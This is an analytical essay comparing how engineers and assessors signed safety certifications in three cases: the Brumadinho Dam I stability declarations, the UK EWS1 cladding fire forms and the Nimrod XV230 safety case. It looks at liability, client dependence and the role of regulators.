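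TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. In TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, the company said that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, that qualified engineers in Brazil had prepared them, and that the German parent company wasn't involved. It also said that the dam "was stable" when the declarations were issued and that an official inspection in November 2018 had found no safety problems. Vale declined to comment to TNOnline. It denied the American securities regulator's 2022 allegations that it had obtained fraudulent certificates, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims*.

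The word "stable" can mean that a dam is standing, or that it has enough margin to keep standing if conditions get a little worse. Dam I was standing in September 2018, but the people working below it needed it to have that margin too.

### The collapse

The dam failed at 12.28 p.m. Robertson and colleagues found from video that the slope collapsed in less than ten seconds, and that 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings, about three-quarters of what the dam held, flowed out within five minutes. The mud buried a canteen for Vale's workers, other mine buildings, and houses further down.

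There was almost no visible warning. Drone footage taken a week before the collapse showed nothing wrong, and radar and instruments inside the dam had detected no significant movement. Satellite images that the panel analysed afterwards showed parts of the face moving by less than 36 millimetres a year, consistent with normal settling. The low undrained factor of safety was probably the clearest warning available.

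The panel concluded that the tailings had liquefied and that the dam had been "marginally stable", meaning close to failure in undrained conditions. TÜV SÜD's engineers seem to have calculated the margin fairly accurately, since a factor of safety of 1.09 implies roughly the same thing. If the prosecutors are right, the engineers were wrong to judge so small a margin acceptable.

Investigators disagree about what set off the liquefaction. The panel blamed slow internal movement combined with heavy rain, which had weakened the drier material near the surface. A crew was drilling a borehole in the dam when it failed, but the panel's computer simulations indicated that the drilling couldn't have caused the collapse. Brazil's Federal Police concluded that drilling with water injection was the decisive cause, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem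 em Brumadinho*. Brasil de Fato reports that the police blamed a procedure that Vale and TÜV SÜD had chosen in breach of international technical rules.

If the police are right, TÜV SÜD may be held responsible for the drilling as well as the certificate. On either account, a fairly small disturbance destroyed the dam, and a higher factor of safety is meant to protect against such disturbances.

### What Vale and TÜV SÜD have had to answer for

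Vale has paid far more than its certifier. In February 2021 it agreed to a settlement worth 37.7 billion reais with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016, and estimated that the collapse had wiped more than $4 billion off the company's market value. Vale settled that case in March 2023 for $55.9 million, according to a database kept by NYU Law. Because of the settlement, no trial tested the allegations about the certificates. Brazil's mining regulator, however, concluded in a technical report that Vale had withheld information that could have prevented the disaster, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020).

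A Brazilian court has banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country, iG reports. The largest claim against the company is in Munich, where it is based. About 1,450 survivors and relatives of the dead, together with the municipalities of Brumadinho and Mário Campos, are seeking more than €600 million. They argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, the authorities would have evacuated people and restricted work at the mine. An attempt to settle in 2021 failed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* (2026).

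The German court is applying Brazilian law, so it appointed a specialist to explain that law and heard him over three days in May 2026. It has also appointed a geotechnical expert, whose job is to say whether a factor of 1.09 was sufficient, according to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The engineers had to answer the same question before they signed, almost eight years earlier.

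In December 2026 the judges began hearing the engineers. Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reports that one of the Brazilians, who is also a defendant at home, testified that he hadn't discussed technical questions with his German colleague. But he also said that the Brazilian team had seen the German as a kind of superior, according to dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. The claimants' lawyer says that the Brazilians had doubts and showed the German a presentation, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. The German's role matters because the parent company denies any part in the declarations. iG expects more hearings in the first half of 2027 and a ruling that year.

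The criminal cases have moved slowly. Four days after the collapse, Brazilian police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers and three Vale employees. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional cases, soon released all five, ((o))eco's *STJ manda soltar engenheiros que atestaram segurança de Brumadinho* reported. State prosecutors charged 16 people in early 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD. In October 2021 the Superior Court ruled that the state courts had no jurisdiction. According to Expresso Carioca's *STF decidirá sobre competência para julgar tragédia em Brumadinho* (2022), one reason was that the case involved allegedly false statements to a federal agency and so belonged in federal court.

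Each of the 16 people now faces environmental charges and 270 counts of homicide, on the theory that they accepted the risk of killing. Vale and TÜV SÜD face only the environmental charges. Witnesses have been testifying since February 2026. The engineers' lawyers tried to end the case by arguing that the police report on the drilling had replaced the original accusation with a different one. The Superior Court of Justice unanimously rejected that argument in June 2026, reasoning that long neglect and a final trigger could both have played a part. It had reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive earlier that month, according to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026). The defendants won't be questioned before March 2027.

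Munich prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019. They had not charged him by the start of December 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the complaint. The time limit expires in January 2029. Folhapress reports that German media found investigators first went to TÜV SÜD's headquarters to collect evidence in 2024. The prosecutors attribute the delay to the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

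### Why the threat of liability didn't prevent the signature

On paper, the engineers who signed stability declarations had more reason to be careful than most signatories, because they risked their licences, their employer's money and possibly prison. The declaration went to a federal agency, so a false one could be a crime even if the dam never failed.

TÜV SÜD's dependence on Vale is the most obvious explanation, because its employees wrote about it themselves. TÜV SÜD would have lost business immediately if it had refused to sign, while a bad signature would harm it only if the dam failed or somebody checked the work. If the prosecutors are right about the other consultancies, the engineers could also see that Vale might just hire another firm if they refused.

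But many professionals depend on their clients and still refuse to sign some things. Signing was easier here because the minimum factor of safety for undrained conditions was a matter of practice, not law. An engineer who calculated a factor of 1.09 and called it sufficient was giving an opinion, which is much easier to defend in court, and perhaps easier to live with, than lying by inventing a factor of 1.3. A legal minimum would have removed that option but not the pressure to sign, and an engineer can raise the factor by choosing more optimistic figures for the strength of the tailings. In Massachusetts, site scores bunched just below the cut-off that brought closer state supervision.

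The engineers may also have thought a collapse unlikely. An engineer can't tell from a factor of safety of 1.09 whether a dam has a one in ten or a one in a thousand chance of failing in the coming year. This dam had stood for more than forty years, nobody was adding to it, and the instruments showed nothing alarming. Each declaration also had to hold only until the next one, about six months later. Even if the annual risk had been as high as 2 per cent, there would have been a 98 per cent chance of no collapse in the year an engineer signed.

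A refusal two weeks after the collapse provides some evidence for this explanation. On 8 February 2019 the consultancy Walm refused to declare another Vale dam, Sul Superior, stable, and the authorities evacuated about 500 people from the area below it. Vale was still the client, and the new limits on factors of safety were not yet in force, but dam engineers in Brazil had just seen a certified dam kill hundreds of people and two of its certifiers go to jail. One refusal can't prove much, and Sul Superior may have been in worse condition than Dam I. Still, it suggests that liability can affect a signatory who thinks a disaster is likely, even when the client is paying. It also lends some support to the claimants in Munich, who say that a refusal at Dam I would have led to an evacuation.

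An official might have caught the problem, but only by reading the calculations. If TÜV SÜD is right about the November 2018 inspection, officials visited the dam two months before it failed and raised no concerns, which isn't surprising because there was little to see. An official who read the file would have found the safety factor of 1.09 but, without a legal minimum, would have had to argue with TÜV SÜD's specialists about whether it was enough. The official could at least have asked Vale what its previous consultants had calculated.

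Vale's power as the client and the lack of a fixed minimum safety margin seem to me the most important of these explanations because their effects combined. Vale's business gave the engineers a reason to accept a low margin, and without a fixed minimum they could do so without openly breaking a rule.

### The rules since 2019

In February 2019, after the collapse, the regulator banned the upstream method and ordered owners to dismantle existing upstream dams. Congress put the ban into law in 2020 and raised the maximum fine for breaking dam safety rules to 1 billion reais. The regulator's 2019 rules also give engineers a firmer standard by prohibiting a minimum safety factor below 1.3 for undrained conditions before the tailings lose their strength. Dam I's factor of 1.09 would not have met that standard, regardless of the engineers' judgment.

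The person with the highest authority in the mining company must now also sign the declaration. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim that the decision belonged to the engineers. But the engineers are just as dependent on the company, which still hires the firm that inspects its dams.

Engineers' refusals to declare dams stable rose quickly. By April 2019 the regulator had halted operations at more than fifty dams whose owners had sent no declaration or one that didn't attest that the dam was stable. Some of those dams had presumably been as weak the year before, when engineers certified them. But the count includes missing declarations as well as refusals, and it comes from the weeks when engineers were most frightened, so it can't show how much the new rules contributed or whether the caution has lasted.

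Publishing the factor of safety behind every declaration would be a better test. If many of the factors were just above 1.3, the regulator would know which calculations to check first.

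## The external wall fire form in the United Kingdom

The engineers who certified Brazil's Dam I signed even though the law set no minimum for the most important safety margin. British fire assessors faced a similarly unclear standard after the Grenfell Tower fire, but too few of them were willing to sign the external wall fire form, and thousands of people couldn't sell their flats.

In June 2017 fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Other towers had similar walls, which worried mortgage lenders. Flat buyers in England usually get a long lease, while a separate owner holds the building and its outer walls. That owner can often pass the cost of repairs on to the leaseholders. If a bank lent on a flat in a clad tower, the borrower might owe a large repair bill and nobody might want to buy the flat.

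Government advice made lenders more nervous. *Advice on external wall systems that do not incorporate Aluminium Composite Material* (2018), from the housing ministry (MHCLG), covered residential blocks at least 18 metres high. It accepted an existing wall as safe only if the materials barely burned or the whole wall system had passed a large-scale fire test. Owners of other walls were told to seek professional advice and consider repairs. The law firm Devonshires pointed out in *What new government safety guidance means for tall building owners* that these criteria left out fire-engineered solutions, in which an engineer argues that the building's design as a whole controls the risk.

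Many existing towers met neither condition. Peter Apps, a journalist at the trade magazine Inside Housing, writes in *The story explained* that earlier government guidance had allowed combustible materials on some walls, and that the note was an attempt to reinterpret that guidance retrospectively. Lenders began refusing mortgages on flats in these towers. According to Strong and Sellars (2025), in *RICS clarifies future for EWS1 forms*, the government asked the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) to devise a process that would allow sales to resume. In December 2019, RICS and two lenders' associations introduced the External Wall System 1 (EWS1) form.

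### Five possible ratings

The signatory of the original *Form EWS1* (2019) confirms having used reasonable skill and care to investigate the main materials in a building's outer walls, then chooses one of five ratings. The form also refers to "attachments", which are mostly balconies.

| Rating | What the signatory states | Usual response from lenders before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The wall is unlikely to burn, and no attachment contains much combustible material | Accept |
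| A2 | The wall is unlikely to burn, and a risk assessment found that the attachments need no work | Accept |
| A3 | The wall is unlikely to burn, but the attachments may need work | Refuse |
| B1 | The wall contains combustible material, but the fire risk is low enough that it needs no work | Accept |
| B2 | The wall contains combustible material and isn't adequately safe | Refuse |

Any suitably knowledgeable member of a construction profession could give an A rating, which depended mainly on identifying materials. A B rating required expertise in fire risk, such as that of a Chartered Engineer belonging to the Institution of Fire Engineers (IFE). The signatory decided how many places on the wall to open up. Design drawings alone weren't sufficient evidence, but photographs taken by someone else could be. The form was valid for five years.

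Under the form's terms, the signatory was responsible only to the client, typically the building's owner, and not to the lenders and buyers the form was meant to reassure. A lender that wanted to rely on the form had to contact the signatory's firm. These terms were presumably meant to prevent claims like those that lenders and investors had brought against auditors. But English law doesn't let a firm use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

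No regulator reviewed the form. The government's guidance, *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance (PII) Scheme*, described it as a mortgage valuation tool, not a regulatory requirement or a safety assessment. Lenders checked it instead. Bath Building Society's *EWS1 guidance* (2021), for example, required a single clearly marked rating of A1, A2 or B1 and a signatory with the right professional membership. A clerk could check both without knowing whether the wall was safe. The assessor's detailed report, if there was one, normally stayed with the client.

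### Two assessors, one wall

An assessor choosing between B1 and B2 had to decide how much fire risk was acceptable. Under the 2019 form, this meant judging whether the walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", considering the building's height, use and position. The assessor had to take account of both the current rules and those in force when the building was built. These could lead to opposite conclusions, because the government had banned combustible materials in the walls of new high-rise flats in December 2018 but hadn't applied the ban to existing buildings.

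A month after the form appeared, MHCLG's *Advice for Building Owners of Multi-storey, Multi-occupied Residential Buildings* (2020) told owners of buildings of any height to consider the risk of fire spreading up the outside, how vulnerable the residents were and where the escape routes ran. It warned that existing walls containing combustible materials "may not meet an appropriate standard of safety", but it set no level of acceptable risk for lower blocks.

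Suppose a 15-metre block, built lawfully in 2010, has brick walls with strips of timber cladding beside the windows. One assessor reads the warning about combustible materials, notes that fire could climb the timber from floor to floor, and chooses B2. Another notes that the strips are narrow and the residents have two staircases, and chooses B1. Both could have used reasonable skill and care, and each could probably defend the rating under the test from the *Bolam* case if the client sued. But a B2 rating would normally prevent a leaseholder from selling to a buyer with a mortgage, while a B1 rating would allow the sale.

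Lawyers disputed how much authority the advice had. A post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog (2021) argued that the notes went further than the Building Regulations. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Supplementary advice for building owners of residential buildings* (2020), the ministry issued a one-page clarification that the January advice wasn't the law. But an assessor who gave a B1 rating and later faced a claim would have had to explain to a court why she had been less cautious than the government's expert panel.

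### Why so few people would sign

A competent assessor might turn the work down because her expected loss from a claim can exceed her fee. In a hypothetical case, she charges £10,000 to survey a block and thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that a B1 rating will lead to a £10 million claim. Her expected loss is £20,000, twice her fee. She might still sign if she is insured, but without insurance she would do better to refuse the job, even if she is fairly sure that the wall is safe.

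Many assessors couldn't get insurance. Inside Housing's *Government-backed PI insurance scheme opens in attempt to ‘unblock’ EWS bottleneck* reports that few insurers would cover this work, because they feared the form's wording shifted responsibility to the signatory and exposed them to unlimited liability. Insurers also had little basis for pricing the risk, because nobody had written down what a careful assessment involved. An assessor whose insurer withdrew could also lose cover for forms she had already signed.

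An assessor who did sign had a reason to choose B2. Wrongly approving a wall could lead to residents' deaths and a ruinous claim against her, while most of the cost of wrongly condemning one would fall on leaseholders, to whom the form denied any responsibility. The client might object to a B2 rating, especially if it had to pay for the work, so she also had some reason to avoid one. But two fire safety advisers described the resulting crisis as an "overreaction" to the government's advice, according to Inside Housing's *RICS launches consultation on guidance for valuing flats with cladding*.

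The January 2020 advice worsened the shortage of assessors because lenders began asking for forms on lower blocks too. Some leaseholders waited years for a form. Surveyors who couldn't estimate the cost of repairs sometimes valued flats at zero. Inside Housing's *Major mortgage lenders reveal mixed approach on cladding* explains that after an A3 or B2 rating, owners could typically sell only to cash buyers, often at a huge discount.

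The shortage of insurance also affected the surveyors who valued flats. Inside Housing's *Homes England scraps ‘unviable’ scheme to secure valuations* describes one leaseholder who bought her flat for £476,000 with a government loan. She waited months for a surveyor willing to value it and spent more than £4,000, including loan interest. The surveyor valued the flat at £332,000, about 30 per cent less than she paid, partly because of a 20 per cent deduction. This is a single case, and not all of the fall was due to cladding.

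### Fewer forms and more signatories

RICS first tried to reduce demand for the form. It consulted on when a valuer should need to ask for one, received 390 responses, and published guidance for valuers in 2021. Later that year the housing secretary, Robert Jenrick, announced that blocks under 18 metres would no longer need a form. The government's expert panel had looked at fires in such buildings and found no systemic risk.

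Lenders didn't change their policies. Inside Housing's *Two-thirds of high-rise flats still require EWS1 form, latest data reveals* reports that they decided to wait for RICS to change its guidance, and that RICS kept its position after a five-month consultation. Ministers couldn't repeal the requirement for the form because it came from the banks. A regulator that reviewed these walls could have told the banks which ones it accepted, but the government could offer only its panel's general view of the risk.

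RICS also tried to increase the supply of assessors with a training course launched in 2021. According to Fire Safety Matters' *New PII scheme for EWS 1 assessors outlined*, the government spent nearly £700,000 on training. RICS's *Form EWS1* (2022), the third edition, lets qualified professionals who have passed the course give B ratings to buildings under 18 metres, even if they lack a fire engineer's credentials. Strong, RICS's director of building standards, says the competence requirements haven't changed, but the 2019 form didn't offer this route.

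Insurance took longer. In 2021 RICS began requiring insurers to cover fire safety claims on buildings of four storeys or fewer. For taller buildings, the government promised in February 2021 to back a special insurance scheme, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2022). The scheme did not open until September 2022. The government accepted unlimited liability for claims. Its actuaries expected losses of about £100 million, which premiums were supposed to cover.

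MHCLG's *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme* (2025), a report to Parliament, says that assessors bought fewer policies than expected, but doesn't give the number. The scheme closed in October 2023 after thirteen months, instead of the planned five years. The ministry says this was because commercial insurers had returned with competitive prices and wider cover. Premiums were meant to cover the scheme's full cost but won't. The government could now lose up to £70 million, and claims could arrive until 2038.

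That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they came back. By then insurers had a written method for judging an assessor's work, and the government had entered the market as a competitor. Lenders had also become less strict. In January 2023 six large banks changed their rules to allow loans on some flats with dangerous cladding, usually if there was a funded plan to repair the building.

### What PAS 9980 changed

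In January 2022, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a written method for assessing the walls of existing blocks of flats, the code of practice *PAS 9980*. The government withdrew its 2020 advice, *Building safety advice for building owners, including fire doors*, the same month. The withdrawal notice says that people had wrongly interpreted the advice and used it to justify an excessively risk-averse approach. Some had assumed that any combustible material in a wall had to be removed.

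Under PAS 9980, the assessor identifies what makes a fire on a particular wall more or less dangerous and considers measures that could reduce the risk. The assessor also weighs the benefit of any work against its cost and practicality. The code allows some combustible materials to stay. The 2022 edition of the form requires signatories to follow PAS 9980 and give the client a report. In the first edition, B2 meant that the wall didn't achieve "an adequate standard of safety". It now means that the signatory considers the fire risk high enough to require work.

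In the timber-clad block, the cautious assessor would now find it harder to choose B2 just because timber burns. She would have to consider the width of the strips and the two staircases. If she chose B1, she could use the code to defend her decision. But the code doesn't specify an acceptable probability of death or offer ready-made answers for particular kinds of wall. The two assessors would have to consider the same evidence, and they could still disagree about whether the remaining risk justified the cost of removing the timber.

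It is hard to tell whether ratings changed, because nobody appears to have published how many buildings received each rating before and after January 2022, or to have sent several assessors to the same wall. The government's insurance scheme audited the assessments it covered for compliance with PAS 9980. Those audits could have shown how often assessors departed from the code, but MHCLG's report to Parliament doesn't give the results.

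The evidence on the supply of signatures is a little better. Commercial insurers were covering the work again within two years of the code's publication, although the code was only one of several changes. Demand for forms remained high for tall buildings. From April to June 2023, the six biggest lenders asked for a form in 62 per cent of valuations in buildings of more than seven storeys, up from 53 per cent in the previous quarter. The share was 32 per cent for blocks of five or six storeys and 2 per cent for low-rise ones. These figures don't show how long anyone waited for a signature or how many buildings failed.

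PAS 9980 also didn't satisfy the companies that insure the buildings themselves. According to Inside Housing's *Government warns insurers as landlords see 400% hike in premiums*, some owners who had repaired a block to the new standard faced premium increases of up to 400 per cent or couldn't get cover. The code covers the danger to residents, who may all escape a fire that destroys the building. A wall can therefore be safe enough for a B1 rating and still be a bad risk for the insurer that would have to pay for rebuilding.

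### The Tri Fire forms

Adam Kiziak's company, Tri Fire, signed many EWS1 forms. According to Inside Housing's *Institution of Fire Engineers sanctions prolific fire assessor and former chair*, the IFE suspended him on 21 August 2024, while his firm was still on the approved panel for a government cladding scheme. Inside Housing's *Government officials warned about fire risk assessor two years before his removal* later reported that officials had heard "troubling" accounts of his work two years before they took him off the list.

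According to Inside Housing's *Five MPs call for fraud investigation and inquiry over EWS1 failures*, the MPs said the grounds for the suspension included inadequate professional indemnity insurance, policy exclusions that he hadn't disclosed, and failures of competence and accuracy. A lender reading one of his forms couldn't have known about the insurance, because the form has no field for details of the signatory's policy.

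The signatures apparently continued after the suspension. The Engineering Council, which keeps the national register of engineers, said in its *Statement on Mr Adam Kiziak and Tri Fire Ltd* (2025) that the reported problems mainly concerned what Kiziak and the company did after he was suspended. BBC's *Suspended engineer accused of forging fire safety certificates for high-rise flats* reported an allegation that he had used another engineer's credentials and signature without permission. Kiziak strenuously denies this. The IFE then expelled him for not complying with the sanction, according to Inside Housing's *Fire engineer fully expelled from professional body*.

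Nationwide, NatWest and HSBC stopped accepting Adam Kiziak's assessments. One leaseholder's building had just finished four years of cladding repairs, but she again couldn't sell her flat because Kiziak had signed off the building. In *Adam Kiziak outcome*, the IFE explained that expelling him didn't automatically invalidate his earlier assessments. It keeps no register of the buildings its members inspect, so it couldn't give owners a list of the ones he had assessed. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the state receives every opinion a licensed site professional signs.

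The authorities didn't take over the review. Nottinghamshire's fire service and Nottingham City Council said in *Adam Kiziak and Tri Fire Ltd* that they wouldn't rely on Tri Fire's work unless another qualified professional verified it. The building safety minister told an MP that evidence of fraud should go to RICS and the relevant professional body, and repeated that the form wasn't a legal requirement. For most leaseholders, the practical remedy was to get the building's owner to pay for another assessment.

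The professional body punished the signatory in this case in less than a year, faster than the licensing board in Massachusetts. But leaseholders bore much of the harm, because lenders stopped trusting the signature and rejected accurate forms along with any bad ones. The case has also made building owners more willing to question assessments that developers supply, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *FRAEW and fire safety assessments*. Some of those developers have promised to repair unsafe buildings, so they save money if an assessor finds that a wall needs no work.

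### The form and the Building Safety Regulator today

RICS expects the form to disappear eventually. Under the Fire Safety Act 2021, a block's legally required fire risk assessment must consider its outer walls, and lenders can use that assessment instead of the form. EWS1 forms began to expire in December 2024, but Strong and Sellars say most lenders won't demand a complete reassessment. The government has agreed to regulate fire engineers, as the Grenfell inquiry recommended. An updated PAS 9980 was due in late 2025, but BSI's catalogue still listed the 2022 edition as current in May 2026.

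Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reports that the government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings for possible cladding work, 12 per cent more than in January. The Remediation of Unsafe Cladding Bill had its second reading in October 2026. It would legally require those responsible for unsafe buildings to fix them, according to MHCLG's *More people protected as government acts to make more homes safe* (2026).

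A regulator now also examines safety cases for high-rise flats in England. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, whoever is responsible for an occupied residential building of at least 18 metres or seven storeys must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take "all reasonable steps" to control them, and explain this in a safety case report. The Act doesn't require a licensed professional to sign the report. When the Building Safety Regulator calls in a building for assessment, its staff examine the report and decide whether to issue a certificate that the responsible person is meeting these duties. They must judge whether the steps were reasonable, so they review adequacy as well as paperwork.

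This review needs specialist staff, and the regulator already has trouble keeping up with its other work. Loc reports that it was taking 33 weeks to process approvals for building work, a figure that doesn't cover safety case reports. The regulator's certificate also doesn't oblige a bank to lend. Blocks below both height limits don't get this review, so a lender worried about their walls still has to rely on a professional hired by the building's owner.

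## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

In the early 2000s, British military aircraft had no separate regulator with its own staff to read their safety cases, as England's Building Safety Regulator has for tall blocks of flats. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) owned the aircraft, commissioned their safety cases and decided whether to accept them. One of these safety cases covered the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. In September 2006, about a year after the MOD finished the Nimrod safety case, one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

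The defence secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out why. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in 2009. According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third and accepted the result. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

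### Open, unclassified and tolerable

The safety case for an aircraft usually depends on a list of hazards. Engineers give each hazard a risk class based on their judgement of how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. They also record what keeps the risk down and the evidence for it. A hazard is "unclassified" until it has a risk class, and "open" until all of this work is finished.

BAE Systems handed over its part of the safety case in 2004 with 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. At least one hazard was in both groups, so between 40 and just under 70 per cent were unfinished. For many of these hazards, BAE's reports offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

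The hazard in both groups was H73, a fire started by a hot air duct. The duct ran through a compartment next to one of the fuel tanks. If fuel collected there and touched the hot metal, it could ignite and destroy the aircraft.

The danger had built up in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a branch to supply a cooling unit in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which could overflow, in about 1989. An engineer who looked at only one of these changes might not have noticed the danger.

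The project team then had to classify the hazards that BAE had left, and it classed H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the team's reasoning was "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic" and that the risk plainly wasn't tolerable. The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that somebody had made a mistake in the hazard assessment and that, with hindsight, they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly, according to a BBC report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

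In Brazil, engineers had calculated the safety margin of Dam I and had to decide whether it was enough. For H73, nobody had properly worked out the risk, so a precise definition of "tolerable" to compare it with wouldn't have helped much.

Haddon-Cave blamed this partly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only about half that time and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were putting heavier demands on the fleet. In November 2004 the cooling unit's duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The safety case wasn't yet finished, so the project team could still have gone back to H73.

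### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province, minutes after refuelling in the air. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave described the accident as the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but investigators had photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. The coroner reached a different view of the fuel's source. BAE's first response was that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business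 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The disagreement about the source matters less for the safety case, since a proper study of H73 would have had to consider any fuel that could reach the duct.

Haddon-Cave concluded that if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, the fire risk would have been found and dealt with, and XV230 would not have been lost. That is not certain, because the MOD would also have had to act on a warning about an aircraft it needed for two wars. But a quick remedy was available, and the MOD used it after the accident when it stopped refuelling these aircraft in the air.

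Even then, people disagreed about what was safe enough. The coroner recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave replied that the coroner had misunderstood the British test, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, the owner must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

### How three organisations signed off a report that two had not read properly

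Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed its work and filled it with errors. At the 2004 handover meetings, its representatives gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

The project team could have discovered this from BAE's reports, but it didn't read them carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision, and it didn't follow its own safety management plan. It also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

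QinetiQ was supposed to provide independent advice but never clarified what its job was. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. It later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports, contrary to regulations and standards.

Each organisation's involvement probably reassured the others. BAE knew that a customer and an independent adviser would receive its work. The project team was dealing with the company that knew the aircraft best, and it could cite QinetiQ's agreement. QinetiQ's staff saw an experienced manufacturer presenting its results to a customer who seemed satisfied. Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE had lulled the other two into "a false sense of security", and that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". BAE's managers knew how much work was unfinished, so the company's silence about the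 open hazards was a separate failing.

Signing a safety document without reading it can remove much of the protection that multiple reviewers provide. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a serious flaw one time in five. If all three read the document and their mistakes are independent, they will all miss the flaw once in 125 times. If two of them sign without reading it, the document still has three signatures, but the chance of missing the flaw rises to one in five.

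The term "sign off" may have obscured what a signature meant. In MOD procedures, a person who "agrees" a safety case report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. A person who "endorses" one confirms that it meets policy, procedures and good practice. Neither is claiming that the aircraft is safe enough, but someone who sees only the signature could easily assume so.

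There was also less senior oversight than before. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, chapter 13 of the Review, describes how the MOD's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. During this period the MOD abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits and removed a tier of senior officers who had overseen project leaders. Baber said he had felt "abandoned" when that tier went. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, but didn't think they excused those failures. One critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, disputes Haddon-Cave's account of when the failures began and his choice of whom to blame.

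In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after Haddon-Cave published his findings, BAE accepted "full responsibility" and apologised for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures. This was milder than Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE had deliberately failed to tell its customer about unfinished work. QinetiQ appointed a retired High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to oversee its own investigation. The Ministry of Defence apologised to the families for its mistakes.

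### An adviser without a licence to lose

Unlike the signatories in the earlier cases, who were individuals licensed to sign, QinetiQ was a contractor advising a customer. Haddon-Cave criticised two of its managers, but QinetiQ's authority to sign didn't depend on their professional registration. The MOD owned the aircraft, employed the crew and accepted the risk. There was no outside regulator to receive a certificate, and no buyer or lender relying on one. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the threat of a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing makes a reviewer careful.

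The Nimrod case is more informative about who pays the reviewer. The auditors in Gujarat were hired by the polluting plants they audited, but QinetiQ's customer was the MOD's project team, so its fee didn't depend on BAE, whose reports it was supposed to check. QinetiQ still didn't read the reports. The project team wasn't entirely neutral either, because it was under pressure to save money and probably wanted the work finished.

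A licence might have helped in one respect, because a disciplinary panel can establish whether someone read a report before signing it. A regulator could easily check this by asking the signatory which hazards were open on the day they signed. Anyone who had read BAE's reports on the Nimrod would have known that many hazards were still open.

### Do safety cases turn into paperwork?

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod's safety case was typical of a wider problem, which he called "paper safety". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists the shortcomings he saw in safety cases generally. They were often written to reach the desired conclusion that the aircraft was safe, without involving the people who flew it. They ignored the effects of age and went unused once written. Audits tended to examine how the safety case had been produced rather than whether it was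 right, so they checked compliance when a review of adequacy was needed.

He wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but write its own, make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* gives his six principles, which include keeping the document succinct, "home-grown" and proportionate to the risk. Authors who work with an aircraft are likely to know more about it than a contractor searching through old drawings. But they may also share the belief that it is safe anyway, so someone outside the team still has to challenge them.

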